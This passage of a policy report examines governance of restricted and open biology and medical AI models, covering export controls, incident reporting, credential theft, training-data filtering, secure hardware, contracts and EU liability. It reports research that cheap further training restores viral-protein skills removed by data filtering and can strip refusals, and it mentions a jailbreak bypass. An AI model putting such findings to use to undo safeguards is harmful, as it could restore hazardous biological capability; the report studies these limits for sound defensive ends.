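At least one customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Its case depends on whether someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export unless technology or source code is transferred.

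The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because people can also, with a lot of work, recover a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

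Anthropic obeyed within hours, and the customer took 11 days to sue. Even if the law is on its side, a company that depends on a restricted model can't count on a court to restore access in time.

### Which incidents must developers report?

Three sets of rules cover the most capable models, and all of them put the main duty on the developer.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | State in early December 2026 |
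|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed. The code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm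 to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Separate EU rules, which do not yet apply, will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to tell the provider about serious incidents.

SB 53 has a much higher threshold. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. It also covers tampering with model weights, theft of weights and loss of control of a model, but only if someone is hurt or killed. Deception by a model counts if it misleads the developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York amended its law to resemble California's but kept a shorter deadline.

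Most suspensions would not reach these thresholds. A thief who used the biochemist's login to ask about malware would probably not trigger a report under SB 53, and neither would the Fable 5 bypass, since nobody is known to have used it to hurt anyone. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic filled part of this gap by promising to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to staff its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It didn't set a deadline for notifying officials. Anthropic also proposed grading each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. The bypass that led to the June order would have scored low on at least the first criterion.

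### Reporting what only a platform has seen

The reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, which under the European code means learning that its model was involved. If a platform holds the text and a customer receives the alert, the developer may not learn this for weeks, and it could avoid a duty to report by not asking questions.

To prevent this, the code asks developers to look for incidents in police reports, news coverage and research, and to tell downstream companies and users how to report problems directly. It also lets a developer file an initial report and add details later, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

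A platform could therefore send the developer a short summary instead of the conversation, covering which model was involved, when, what harm followed and whether anyone has stopped it. That is probably enough for a first report. California also lets members of the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so a partner could report there itself if the developer failed to act. But neither route helps if the partner doesn't recognise the incident, and small partners are the least likely to have someone who would.

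### Stolen credentials on two channels

Suppose a thief steals the biochemist's login on a Friday evening. Her laboratory is approved to use a biology model that is available both from its developer and through a cloud platform that runs it. The model and all the times below are invented.

| Time | Developer's own service | Cloud platform |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 20:00 | The thief signs in as the biochemist | The thief uses a credential issued to her |
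| Friday 20:30 | A classifier raises an alert | A classifier raises an alert |
| Friday 21:15 | A reviewer blocks her access and calls the university's security contact | The platform emails the address on the account, which belongs to the finance office |
| Friday 21:45 | The university ends her sessions and resets her login | Nobody has read the email |
| Monday 09:00 | The university is reviewing the thief's questions | Finance forwards the email to IT |
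| Monday 10:15 | | IT matches the credential to her and blocks it |
| Length of the thief's access | 1 hour 15 minutes | 62 hours 15 minutes |

The delay in reading the platform's email accounts for 59½ of the 61 hours between the two channels, so the hosting explains little of the difference. If a security officer had read the email at 21:30 on Friday and IT had again needed 75 minutes to trace the credential, the thief would have lost access at 22:45. The remaining hour and a half is partly because the platform identified a credential rather than a person.

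The example is also favourable to the developer, which has a reviewer on duty and is willing to block someone before asking questions. A developer that sent its email to the same finance office would do no better. A platform could also block the suspicious credential immediately, without knowing whose it was.

Resetting the password may not be enough on either channel, because someone already signed in can sometimes stay signed in, and a temporary cloud credential can keep working until it expires. The university also has to end the sessions and revoke the credentials.

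It should then tell everyone else who might be affected. In the cloud version, the developer may not know that anything happened, so it couldn't warn other customers that the same thief might target them next. The university may also have its own contractual deadline, such as the 24-hour limit in OpenAI's biology access form.

### What should a contact and shut-off plan contain?

Published guidance covers parts of such a plan. The US standards agency NIST, in its 2024 *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, asks organisations to include relevant suppliers in their planning for incidents, response and recovery. AWS tells customers to keep the account's contact details current and to monitor them, and Greenberg Traurig's June advice amounts to an inventory of everything that calls the model. Together with the June withdrawal, they suggest that the developer, platform, partner and customer should agree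 on the following:

- A security contact and a deputy at each party who can answer at night, with phone numbers in case an intruder is reading the email.
- A list of every system that uses the model, including test systems, with the exact model name or alias it calls and what it does if the model disappears.
- Who may block a user, a credential, a project or the whole model without waiting for permission. In Copilot, for example, a company's administrator can turn Fable 5 off for the whole organisation with one setting.
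- Who saves the records before the 30-day deletion, and what summary each party may pass on without revealing the conversation.
- How quickly a partner or platform must tell the developer about serious harm. With legal deadlines as short as 24 hours, "within a week" is too slow.
- A tested replacement model, and what the customer has to repair before it gets the original back.

The customer should rehearse the plan by blocking a test user outside office hours and timing how long it takes for access to stop. It should also switch off the model in a test system to check that the fallback works, because an untested fallback may call the same withdrawn model under another name.

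## What changes when customers run the model on their own machines?

A shut-off plan depends on some company being able to shut the model off. In June, Anthropic was able to stop Claude Fable 5 on its own service within five hours because customers had only ever sent requests to it. Any copies of the weights on customers' own machines would have kept working.

The developer also stops seeing how people use the model. NVIDIA, the chip company, packages AI models for customers to install, and its *Release Notes* describe support for running its packaged language models on machines with no outside connection. For RFdiffusion, a protein-design tool packaged the same way, usage reporting is off by default. If a customer turns it on, NVIDIA receives details such as the type of hardware, but no protein sequences or results. A drug company would want this privacy, but it means NVIDIA has no sequences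 or results to search if it suspects misuse.

When customers download a model's weights, the developer can't correct their copies. It can only publish a better version and hope that people install it. In December 2026, Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* reported that developers had built more than 1,000 specialised models from MedGemma, its open medical model. If Google found a dangerous error in the original, each of those teams would have to correct its own version, and some have probably stopped maintaining theirs.

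The customer has to take over monitoring and updates. It also has to restrict who can copy the model files, because an employee who takes a copy home can use the model without any of the organisation's controls.

### Open downloads, gated licences and packaged models

| Arrangement | What the customer does first | What the supplier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Usually nothing | That someone downloaded the files |
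| Gated licence | Signs in and accepts terms, and sometimes shows an affiliation | An account name, and sometimes contact details or an employer |
| Packaged model in the customer's own cloud account | Accepts the supplier's terms and uses a credential to fetch the package | Which account fetched it |

Packaging a model makes it easier to install but doesn't necessarily prevent the customer from accessing the weights. The main extra safeguard comes from the cloud platform, which can stop the copy it hosts by suspending the customer's account. A customer with another copy elsewhere could keep using that one.

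Developers can also combine these arrangements with hosted access. Carter and Butchello reported in January 2026 that anyone could use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation could download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offered its protein model ESM3 as a hosted service and released a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research.

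### Three current examples

| | Evo 2 from the Arc Institute | MedGemma 2 from Google | Evo 2 packaged by NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version found | Evo 2, described in *Nature* in 2026 | Released 3 December 2026 | 2.2.0, updated 22 September 2026 |
| Who hosts copies | GitHub, Hugging Face and users | Hugging Face, Google Cloud and users | NVIDIA's catalogue and customers |
| Main safeguard left | Training data without certain viruses | Testing by the hospital and review by its clinicians | The same training data |
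| Notable licence condition | Few restrictions | Pass on the limits on use | Do not bypass a guardrail without a similar replacement |

Arc Institute's Evo 2 is the most open of the three. When *Nature* published the work, people had downloaded the model more than 88,000 times from GitHub and over 100,000 times from Hugging Face, and its training data more than 48,000 times. These figures don't show how many people have the model, since one laboratory may download it repeatedly, but a recall is unrealistic after so many downloads.

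NVIDIA supplies Evo 2 through BioNeMo, its range of biology software. According to NVIDIA's *Evo 2* (2026), the software package automatically downloads the model's weights when the customer starts it. The package and the model have separate licences, and the page also lists Apache 2.0, an open-source licence with few conditions. NVIDIA asks developers to check that the software suits their purpose and to deal with unforeseen misuse, so it leaves most of the safety work to them.

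NVIDIA's (2025) model licence, last changed in October 2025, automatically ends a user's rights if they bypass a "guardrail" without replacing it with a similar one. Guardrails include technical limits, encryption and authentication. It is unclear whether training the model on viruses missing from its original data would count as bypassing a guardrail, because a gap in knowledge isn't obviously a limit "contained in the Model". Users could avoid this question by getting the same weights from Arc.

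The newer licence that NVIDIA (2026) published in April has no guardrail clause and describes the user's rights as irrevocable, although they end if the user brings certain lawsuits. The Evo 2 package was still under the older licence in September. A laboratory that uses several NVIDIA packages therefore needs to check the terms of each one.

NVIDIA's *arc / evo2-40b* (2025) also describes a trial service, with its own terms, in which NVIDIA runs the largest Evo 2 model itself. NVIDIA could screen requests or block accounts on that service, but it couldn't do so for a copy running on a customer's machine.

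MedGemma has stricter terms than Evo 2. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* that MedGemma 2 is covered by Google's health AI terms and a separate list of prohibited uses, while the general model it is built on has an Apache licence.

Under the November 2024 version of Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, anyone who shares MedGemma, a modified version of it or an online service built on either must write the same limits into their own contracts and give every recipient a copy of the terms. They must also seek approval from health regulators where the law requires it. Nobody may use MedGemma in a way that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device, which leaves that role to the hospital or company that built the application.

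Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", and if it ends the agreement, the user must delete every copy, including modified ones. Google could enforce these terms on its own cloud, but it has no obvious way to enforce them on a phone that runs the model offline, which is one of the uses it promotes.

With MedGemma, a wrong answer to an honest clinician is a more likely danger than deliberate misuse. Faisal notes that Google hasn't published accuracy scores for the compressed version meant for offline use. A rural clinic that installs this version needs to run its own tests, since results from the full-size model may not apply. Mint's *Google introduces MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that Google requires applications to undergo clinical validation and remain under clinicians' oversight. However, Google can't see whether a clinic has skipped the tests.

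### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers of open biological models rely heavily on excluding hazardous data from training, because this safeguard is built into the weights and nobody has to operate it. Arc excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from Evo 2's training data, but kept viruses that infect only bacteria. EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of ESM3-open's training data.

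Arc tested the safeguard by trying Evo 2 on human viruses. The model was worse at predicting their sequences and at related tasks, and when testers asked it for proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". This is good evidence about the model as Arc released it, but a customer who has the weights can train the model further, so the safeguard also has to work after more training.

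Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models of five sizes from scratch. For each size, it trained one model on all the data and others on data without viral proteins. Arc and other developers usually have no unfiltered but otherwise identical model for comparison, so they can't tell exactly how much capability a filter has removed.

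The researchers tested the models on three tasks: filling in hidden parts of a protein, predicting how a mutation would affect it, and predicting which distant parts of the chain touch when it folds. Filtering made the models worse at these tasks for viral proteins, mostly without harming their work on other proteins. It had more effect on larger models. The table shows how much the mutation scores improved between the smallest and largest models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

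| Proteins tested | Gain without filtering | Gain with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

In the second-largest model, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data, had over 60% of the effect of removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8%. This matters for scientists who study harmless viruses, because the narrower filter leaves those viruses in the data. However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the effect, and the mutation scores for some others hardly changed.

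The researchers undid the safeguard by training the filtered models on the missing material, which restored almost all the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

This result has important limits. The team trained each model only once, used a single design and stopped training earlier than the design's original developers did. The $80 doesn't include the expertise or the work of finding suitable data, though most of the relevant protein data is public. Above all, the tests measured skill with viral proteins, and there is no established way to estimate from such a score the risk that someone could cause harm.

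Two other studies reached similar conclusions about Evo 2. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that, in its tests, a short period of further training undid much of the effect of excluding viral data. Maiwald and colleagues cite another team that improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities with more training, but couldn't tell whether it had recovered everything the filter had removed because it had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

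Filtering hazardous text out of the training data may be the most durable safeguard available for open-weight language models, but it can still be cheap to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without hazardous biology text withstood deliberate retraining on up to 300 million tokens, or fragments of text. Safeguards added after the main training usually fail much sooner. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that retraining on 300 million tokens would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

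Filtering hazardous material out of a model's training data protects well against accidents. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the hazardous knowledge in filtered models, though it weakened some other safeguards. A hospital or laboratory that adapts a filtered model for legitimate work is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by mistake.

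When one developer leaves viral sequences out of its training data, others can also still train on them. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of viral genomes, includes encouraging early results from training on a wide range of viral sequences. Such a model has uses in tracking outbreaks, but it weakens the protection other developers gain by leaving viruses out.

Maiwald and colleagues mention a different technique that would suit trusted access. During training, the developer confines the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the network, which it can later remove. One training run then produces a complete model for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The developer would still need to test whether the public version could relearn the removed knowledge.

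### What can a hosting platform still do?

A platform such as Hugging Face can make people sign in and accept a licence before they download a model. Google's notice for an earlier version of MedGemma, which appears on a copy of that model, told users that their requests would be processed immediately. This process records that someone agreed to the terms, but nobody checks who they are. Some developers go a little further. NVIDIA has required people to share contact details before downloading one of its models, though a false name and a new email address might be enough.

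The platform could ask for more, such as proof that a user works at a research institution. Carter and Butchello want platforms to apply clear and consistent criteria when they check users. The platform has to do this before the download, because afterwards it can cancel the user's account but can't take back the copy of the model.

A platform can also remove a model's page. This stops new downloads from that page, but other users may have uploaded the model elsewhere. For example, a copy of Google's *MedGemma 1.5 model card* appears on Hugging Face under an unrelated user's account. The platform could search for identical files and remove those too, but altered copies would be harder to find, and it can't remove copies on private machines.

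A platform has much more control if it runs the model and users only send requests, because it can filter requests and answers, limit how many requests each account sends, and keep records. A platform could offer a low-risk version of a biology model as an open download and a more capable version through a filtered service. If it offered the same weights both ways, users could avoid the filter by downloading them.

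### Could hardware protect the weights?

Some processors and AI chips can run software in an isolated area whose memory the machine's owner can't normally read. OpenAI's Private Inference uses isolated hardware to hide customers' prompts from OpenAI. A developer could instead use such hardware to protect its model from customers, who could run the model but not copy or alter it.

The developer would send the weights encrypted. The customer's chip would sign a statement of which software it was running, and the developer's server would check the statement before releasing the decryption key. The approved software could include a safety classifier, so the customer couldn't remove the classifier and still use the model. If the key expired every 30 days, the developer could cut off a customer by refusing to renew it, though the customer might keep access for up to 30 days.

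This would let the biochemist's university keep unpublished sequences on its own machines while preserving some of the developer's controls. It would suit a restricted model better than an open one, because scientists couldn't freely inspect or retrain the model. It would add no control over a model like Evo 2, whose weights are already public.

The protection is weaker when the customer is the suspected attacker, since the customer has the machine and unlimited time to tamper with it. Researchers have broken some earlier forms of isolated hardware this way. Expiring keys also make it harder to run a model entirely offline. A hospital with no outside connection would need some other way to renew its key, or a key that lasted so long that the developer could hardly revoke it.

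### Should scientific models be open?

Reproducibility is one of the best arguments for open models. *MedGemma* (Golden and Pilgrim, 2025) points out that a downloaded model stays the same, which matters in medicine. A hospital can test one version and know it will still be using it a year later. By contrast, SecureBio found that a hosted Anthropic model answered noticeably more biology questions in early November than it had a month before.

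A host could solve this by keeping old versions available unchanged. But scientists would have to trust it to do so for years, and a company may retire an unprofitable model or have to withdraw one on a government's orders. An unchanged version also keeps its faults, so a hospital that relies on one should still follow the developer's corrections.

Protecting private data is another good reason to download a model, especially for hospitals that can't send patient records to another company. These hospitals can sometimes use a hosted model as well. As of July 2026, Google's *MedGemma* documentation suggested processing health data locally with the model, then sending anonymised requests to a larger hosted one. The hospital would have to check the anonymisation carefully, since a rare diagnosis and a date can identify a patient without a name.

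Open weights can also help poorer institutions. Jacaranda Health adapted MedGemma to local languages in Tanzania for a text-message service. Mothers report symptoms and receive guidance approved by nurses. Google chose this example to promote its model and gave no figures on health outcomes, but it shows a use that a distant developer might never have built. The smaller MedGemma 2 can run on a phone, so a clinic can use it without a reliable connection or a server.

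Large biology models are different because they need expensive hardware even when the weights are free. NVIDIA tested the largest Evo 2 on one or two of its data-centre chips, which many small laboratories can't afford. Carter and Butchello argue that a hosted service with suitable oversight can reach more scientists than a download. Supporters of open models can reply that outsiders also make models cheaper to run. Arc describes one team that used Evo 2 to build a compact model for studying how DNA folds, cutting the time and memory needed by a factor of 500. This would have been much harder with a hosted service that returned only the model's outputs.

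The main argument for managed access is that a developer can't take back published weights if someone discovers a dangerous use, whereas it can still release the weights of a hosted model later. The usual reply is that withholding one model achieves little when others are available and the training data is public. That reply is persuasive if the model is no better than its open rivals, but much less so if it is well ahead of them.

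The October results also suggest that developers could control a small amount of data instead of every model. Learning about other virus families didn't make the filtered models good at a new one; they needed data from that family. Restricting new data on the most dangerous viruses could therefore make filtering harder to undo, while leaving most biological data open. The restriction would do little about sequences already public, and scientists working on vaccines for those dangerous viruses would need quick access to the restricted data.

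MedGemma seems a good candidate for open weights if hospitals test it, because the main danger is error, which local testing can reduce. Releasing the weights of a leading model of human viruses would be much harder to justify.

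## Who is responsible under contracts and the law?

Google's terms for MedGemma leave testing and regulatory approval to the organisations that build with the model, but those organisations can inspect and retrain their copies. Customers of hosted models accept many of the same responsibilities but are much less able to fix problems.

### Why shared responsibility suits servers better than models

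Cloud platforms divide security work with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. The platform protects its buildings, machines and core software, and the customer protects whatever it runs on them. Under AWS's customer agreement of June 2026, customers must configure the services properly and secure their own data. They are also responsible for everything that happens under their account, even if a stranger did it, unless AWS caused the problem by breaking the agreement. Google Cloud (2025) bases its AI security guidance on the same model.

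This works for a rented server because each side can repair its own part. A hospital that finds a flaw in its database software can install an update. If it instead finds that a hosted model misreads a certain blood test, it can reword its instructions, add a check or stop using the model, but it can't correct the model itself.

The hospital can't inspect the model to find the cause either. AWS's service terms of May 2026 prohibit attempts to extract a model's weights or reproduce its training data. Customers may test AWS's services, but if they publish the results, they must include everything needed to repeat the test. That is difficult if the test uses patients' records or dangerous biology questions.

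### What the contracts ask of customers

AWS tells Bedrock customers that they are responsible for what they and their users put into a model and for the content it generates. AWS's contracts make customers responsible for their content, which includes the model's answers. The contracts also require customers to cover AWS's losses if a third party brings a claim over their use of the service.

Most of the duties OpenAI places on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 customers concern their own staff. Customers must limit who has access, introduce new users to the model, guard against insider threats and remove people who no longer need access. A university can do all of these things, but it can only partly control what a model writes.

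| Contract | What the customer takes on | How much of it the customer controls | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, for Bedrock | Responsibility for inputs and generated content | Most of the input, little of the output | November 2026 |
| Google Cloud, for Claude | Google's terms and Anthropic's terms together | Its own use, but not how the two companies' systems interact | Early December 2026 |
| Anthropic, for its most capable models | Storage and safety review of its traffic, and judging whether answers suit its purpose | Its own checks on the answers | Early December 2026 |
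| OpenAI, for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Limiting, training and removing users | Nearly all of it | June 2026 |

Google Cloud applies separate terms for each outside developer on its platform. A customer using Claude there is bound by both its agreement with Google and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The retention rules in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also apply to the most capable models, and Anthropic says its policies for these models apply on every platform.

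Contracts can also bind people who never deal with the platform. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, dated 27 May 2026, requires certain resellers to impose equivalent duties on their own customers and to give Google the right to enforce those duties directly. Without that right, Google would have to rely on the reseller to enforce them.

Even with two contracts, a customer may find that neither company accepts responsibility for a fault. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for cloud platforms, and AWS offers no warranty for other companies' models. If a safety classifier failed because the two companies' systems didn't work together, each could refer the customer to the other. Before signing, a customer should ask which company will investigate a fault if it's unclear whose system caused it.

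### Audit rights and indemnities

Most audit rights in these contracts belong to the supplier. AWS can ask a customer for information about its content and for copies of its software. Anthropic can ask customers to verify their identity and how they use the service. European data-protection law gives customers some right to check how a supplier handles personal data, but that right doesn't cover how a developer tested its model for dangerous mistakes.

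Large buyers can negotiate for more. *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026), a guide to life-sciences deals from the law firm Goodwin, recommends settling audit rights, limits on training and what happens to a further-trained model when the contract ends. Deleting a drug company's files won't remove what a developer's model has already learned from them. Goodwin also considers warranties over the training data among the most important terms, because a model trained on data the developer had no right to use could compromise years of drug development.

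An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. For a model's answers, AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI offer one mainly against claims that the answers infringe intellectual property, such as copyright:

| Supplier | What the indemnity covers | Some ways to lose it | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Output from Amazon's own listed services, such as Amazon Bio Discovery, but not Claude | Leaving available filters off, or further training that caused the infringement | May 2026 |
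| Anthropic | Paid use of its services and the resulting output | Changing the output, or combining it with other companies' technology | Early December 2026 |
| OpenAI | Output from its API and enterprise products | Disabling or ignoring safety features | November 2026 |

The indemnities from AWS and OpenAI give customers a financial reason to leave safeguards on, but only for intellectual property claims. None of these indemnities would cover a claim over a wrong diagnosis.

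Suppose a hospital pays Anthropic $50,000 a year and a patient wins $2 million from the hospital over a faulty answer from the model. Anthropic's terms cap its liability at the previous 12 months' fees, so the hospital could recover at most 2.5% of the award. It might recover nothing, because the terms also exclude indirect losses. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so if the hospital's staff broke Anthropic's usage policy and an outsider sued Anthropic, the hospital could have to pay the whole judgment.

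Stolen logins are another risk for customers. In the form for its mainline models in biology, OpenAI requires customers to pay for outsiders' claims if anyone uses their approved credentials in breach of the terms, unless they are government bodies that can't legally agree to this. If a thief used the biochemist's login to harm someone, her university could therefore owe OpenAI money.

Restricted models can come with even weaker promises because developers often release them as previews. OpenAI's *Service terms* of November 2026 exclude previews from every indemnity, and OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as a research preview. Anthropic limits its liability for previews to $1,000 or the previous year's fees, whichever is less. Customers who rely on these models for important work should try to negotiate better terms.

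These limits apply only between the companies that agreed to them. A patient hasn't signed any of the contracts, so they don't stop her from suing.

### Who is who under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, assigns duties by role, and one company can hold several roles at once.

| Role | Who holds it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data |
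| Provider of an AI system | Whoever does the same with an application | If the system is high-risk: manage risks, test it, build in logs and human oversight, and show that it meets the rules |
| Distributor | Another company in the supply chain that makes the system available | If high-risk: check the safety marking, declaration and instructions |
| Deployer | An organisation that uses the system in its work | If high-risk: follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep logs for at least six months |

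The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model's provider must give companies building on the model information about its intended tasks, technical requirements and training data, so that they understand its limitations. This is more than many standard contracts offer. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs.

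The duties for general-purpose models already apply, but providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment delayed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices into a part of the Act where most of these duties wouldn't apply directly. Hospitals planning for 2028 should check the status of that proposal.

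### When does a customer become a provider?

A customer can become the provider of a high-risk system without training a model. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, this happens if the customer puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a hospital that sets up a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first could take on a provider's duties, because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use.

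A company that modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes a provider only if it does a great deal of further training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the rules. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the further training used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

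Customers often don't know that figure, because developers keep it secret. The Commission then uses a third of a fixed number of floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives that fixed number as 10²³ for general-purpose models and 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

A rough calculation shows how high these thresholds are. Training takes about six operations for each of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns, for every token of text. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of medical text:

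6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about 1/80 of the lower threshold and 1/8,000 of the higher one. Few hospitals or partners will ever come close. A company that crosses the threshold generally has to document only its own changes, but if the original model has systemic risk, the company also takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

Computing power is a convenient measure because companies can estimate it in advance, but it is a poor guide to danger. Further training that uses little computing power can remove a model's refusals or, as Maiwald and colleagues found, restore skills that a developer had filtered out. The Commission calls its threshold indicative, and the guidelines aren't legally binding, so the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous change as significant. A company reading the FAQ would be unlikely to expect that, because the FAQ presents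 the threshold as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider.

*The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes combining a threshold for computing power with an assessment of whether a change to a model creates or increases risks. This would cover changes that remove safeguards using little computing power. It would also leave small companies less certain about which changes count, so regulators would need to publish clear examples.

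### Which role does a cloud platform hold?

A platform's role can differ from one model to the next, even within the same catalogue.

| What the platform offers | Likely role under the AI Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its own model | Provider of the model | Amazon Nova |
| A model that the developer sells under its own name | The developer is the provider, and the platform has no clear role | Claude on Bedrock |
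| Another developer's model that the platform sells itself | Less clear | Qwen on Bedrock |
| Another company's finished application | Usually distributor, or importer if it brings a foreign company's product into the EU | A diagnostic application in a cloud marketplace |
| Its own finished application | Provider of the system | Amazon Bio Discovery |

AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Claude but AWS as the seller of Qwen, a family of models that Alibaba trained. Selling Qwen doesn't necessarily make AWS its provider, because AWS didn't develop it and offers it under Alibaba's name. Billing is also weak evidence of who the provider is, since AWS bills customers for Claude too. The more important questions are who developed the model, whose name it carries, who first made it available in the EU and whether the platform changed it.

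A developer keeps its duties when it sells through a platform, because the Commission counts cloud services as a way of placing a model on the market. The platform's duties are less certain, because the Act defines a distributor as a company that makes an AI *system* available, and a bare model offered through an API may not be a system. A platform could therefore run the model and its safety classifiers without holding any role that makes it responsible for them under the Act. It would still have duties under its contracts and other laws, but the gap is significant for models like Claude Fable 5, whose main biology safeguards are outside the weights.

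### EU product liability and medical-device rules

The AI Act doesn't give an injured patient a general right to compensation. She can seek it under the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive explicitly includes software, whether a customer installs it or uses it through the cloud.

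Product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. The patient has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. That can be very hard with a model whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect, so the directive helps her in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the company refuses, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes a defect.
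- If the case is still excessively difficult because of its technical complexity, she may only have to show that a defect or the causal link is likely.

The company can rebut these presumptions, but it can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the patient. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for it.

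Each country's law still governs claims based on carelessness. The Commission proposed common EU rules to make such claims easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Software that counts as a medical device must also meet the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745). Whether it counts depends largely on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer sets through the instructions and marketing. Software meant to inform diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an independent body before sale, and the requirements are stricter the more harm a wrong decision could cause.

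This is why developers disclaim medical uses. AWS's terms allow its AI services to support healthcare but not to make clinical decisions on their own, and OpenAI's terms exclude diagnosis and treatment. A partner that builds a diagnostic product anyway will normally become its manufacturer. The disclaimer is less convincing if the developer also advertises the model for diagnosing patients.

### A hospital's diagnostic assistant

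Suppose a European partner trains a general model further on patient records and sells it as a diagnostic assistant that reads a doctor's notes and test results and suggests likely illnesses. A cloud platform hosts the model. The partner launches the product in September 2028, by which time the high-risk duties will have started unless the rules change again.

A few months later, a woman comes to a hospital with chest pain. The assistant suggests a strained muscle, the doctor sends her home, and a blood clot in her lung leaves her permanently disabled.

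| Party | Main duties | Evidence it holds | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tell the partner what the original model can and can't do | Test results, version history and the documents it sent | The partner's training caused the error |
| Partner | Manage risks, prove clinical performance, obtain approval and monitor the product | Training data, clinical studies and complaints | The hospital ignored the instructions |
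| Cloud platform | Run the service as agreed | Records of outages, settings and model changes | The service worked and the fault was in the product |
| Hospital | Train staff, follow the instructions, oversee use and keep logs | Patient record, logs and training records | The doctor took reasonable care |

The patient would probably first sue the partner, which is the manufacturer under the product-liability and medical-device rules and the provider of the system under the AI Act. If the partner never tested the assistant properly on patients with her symptoms, a court could presume that the assistant was defective. The partner could argue that scientific knowledge at the time would not have revealed the defect, although some countries may not allow this defence. It couldn't avoid liability by blaming a later software update that it controlled.

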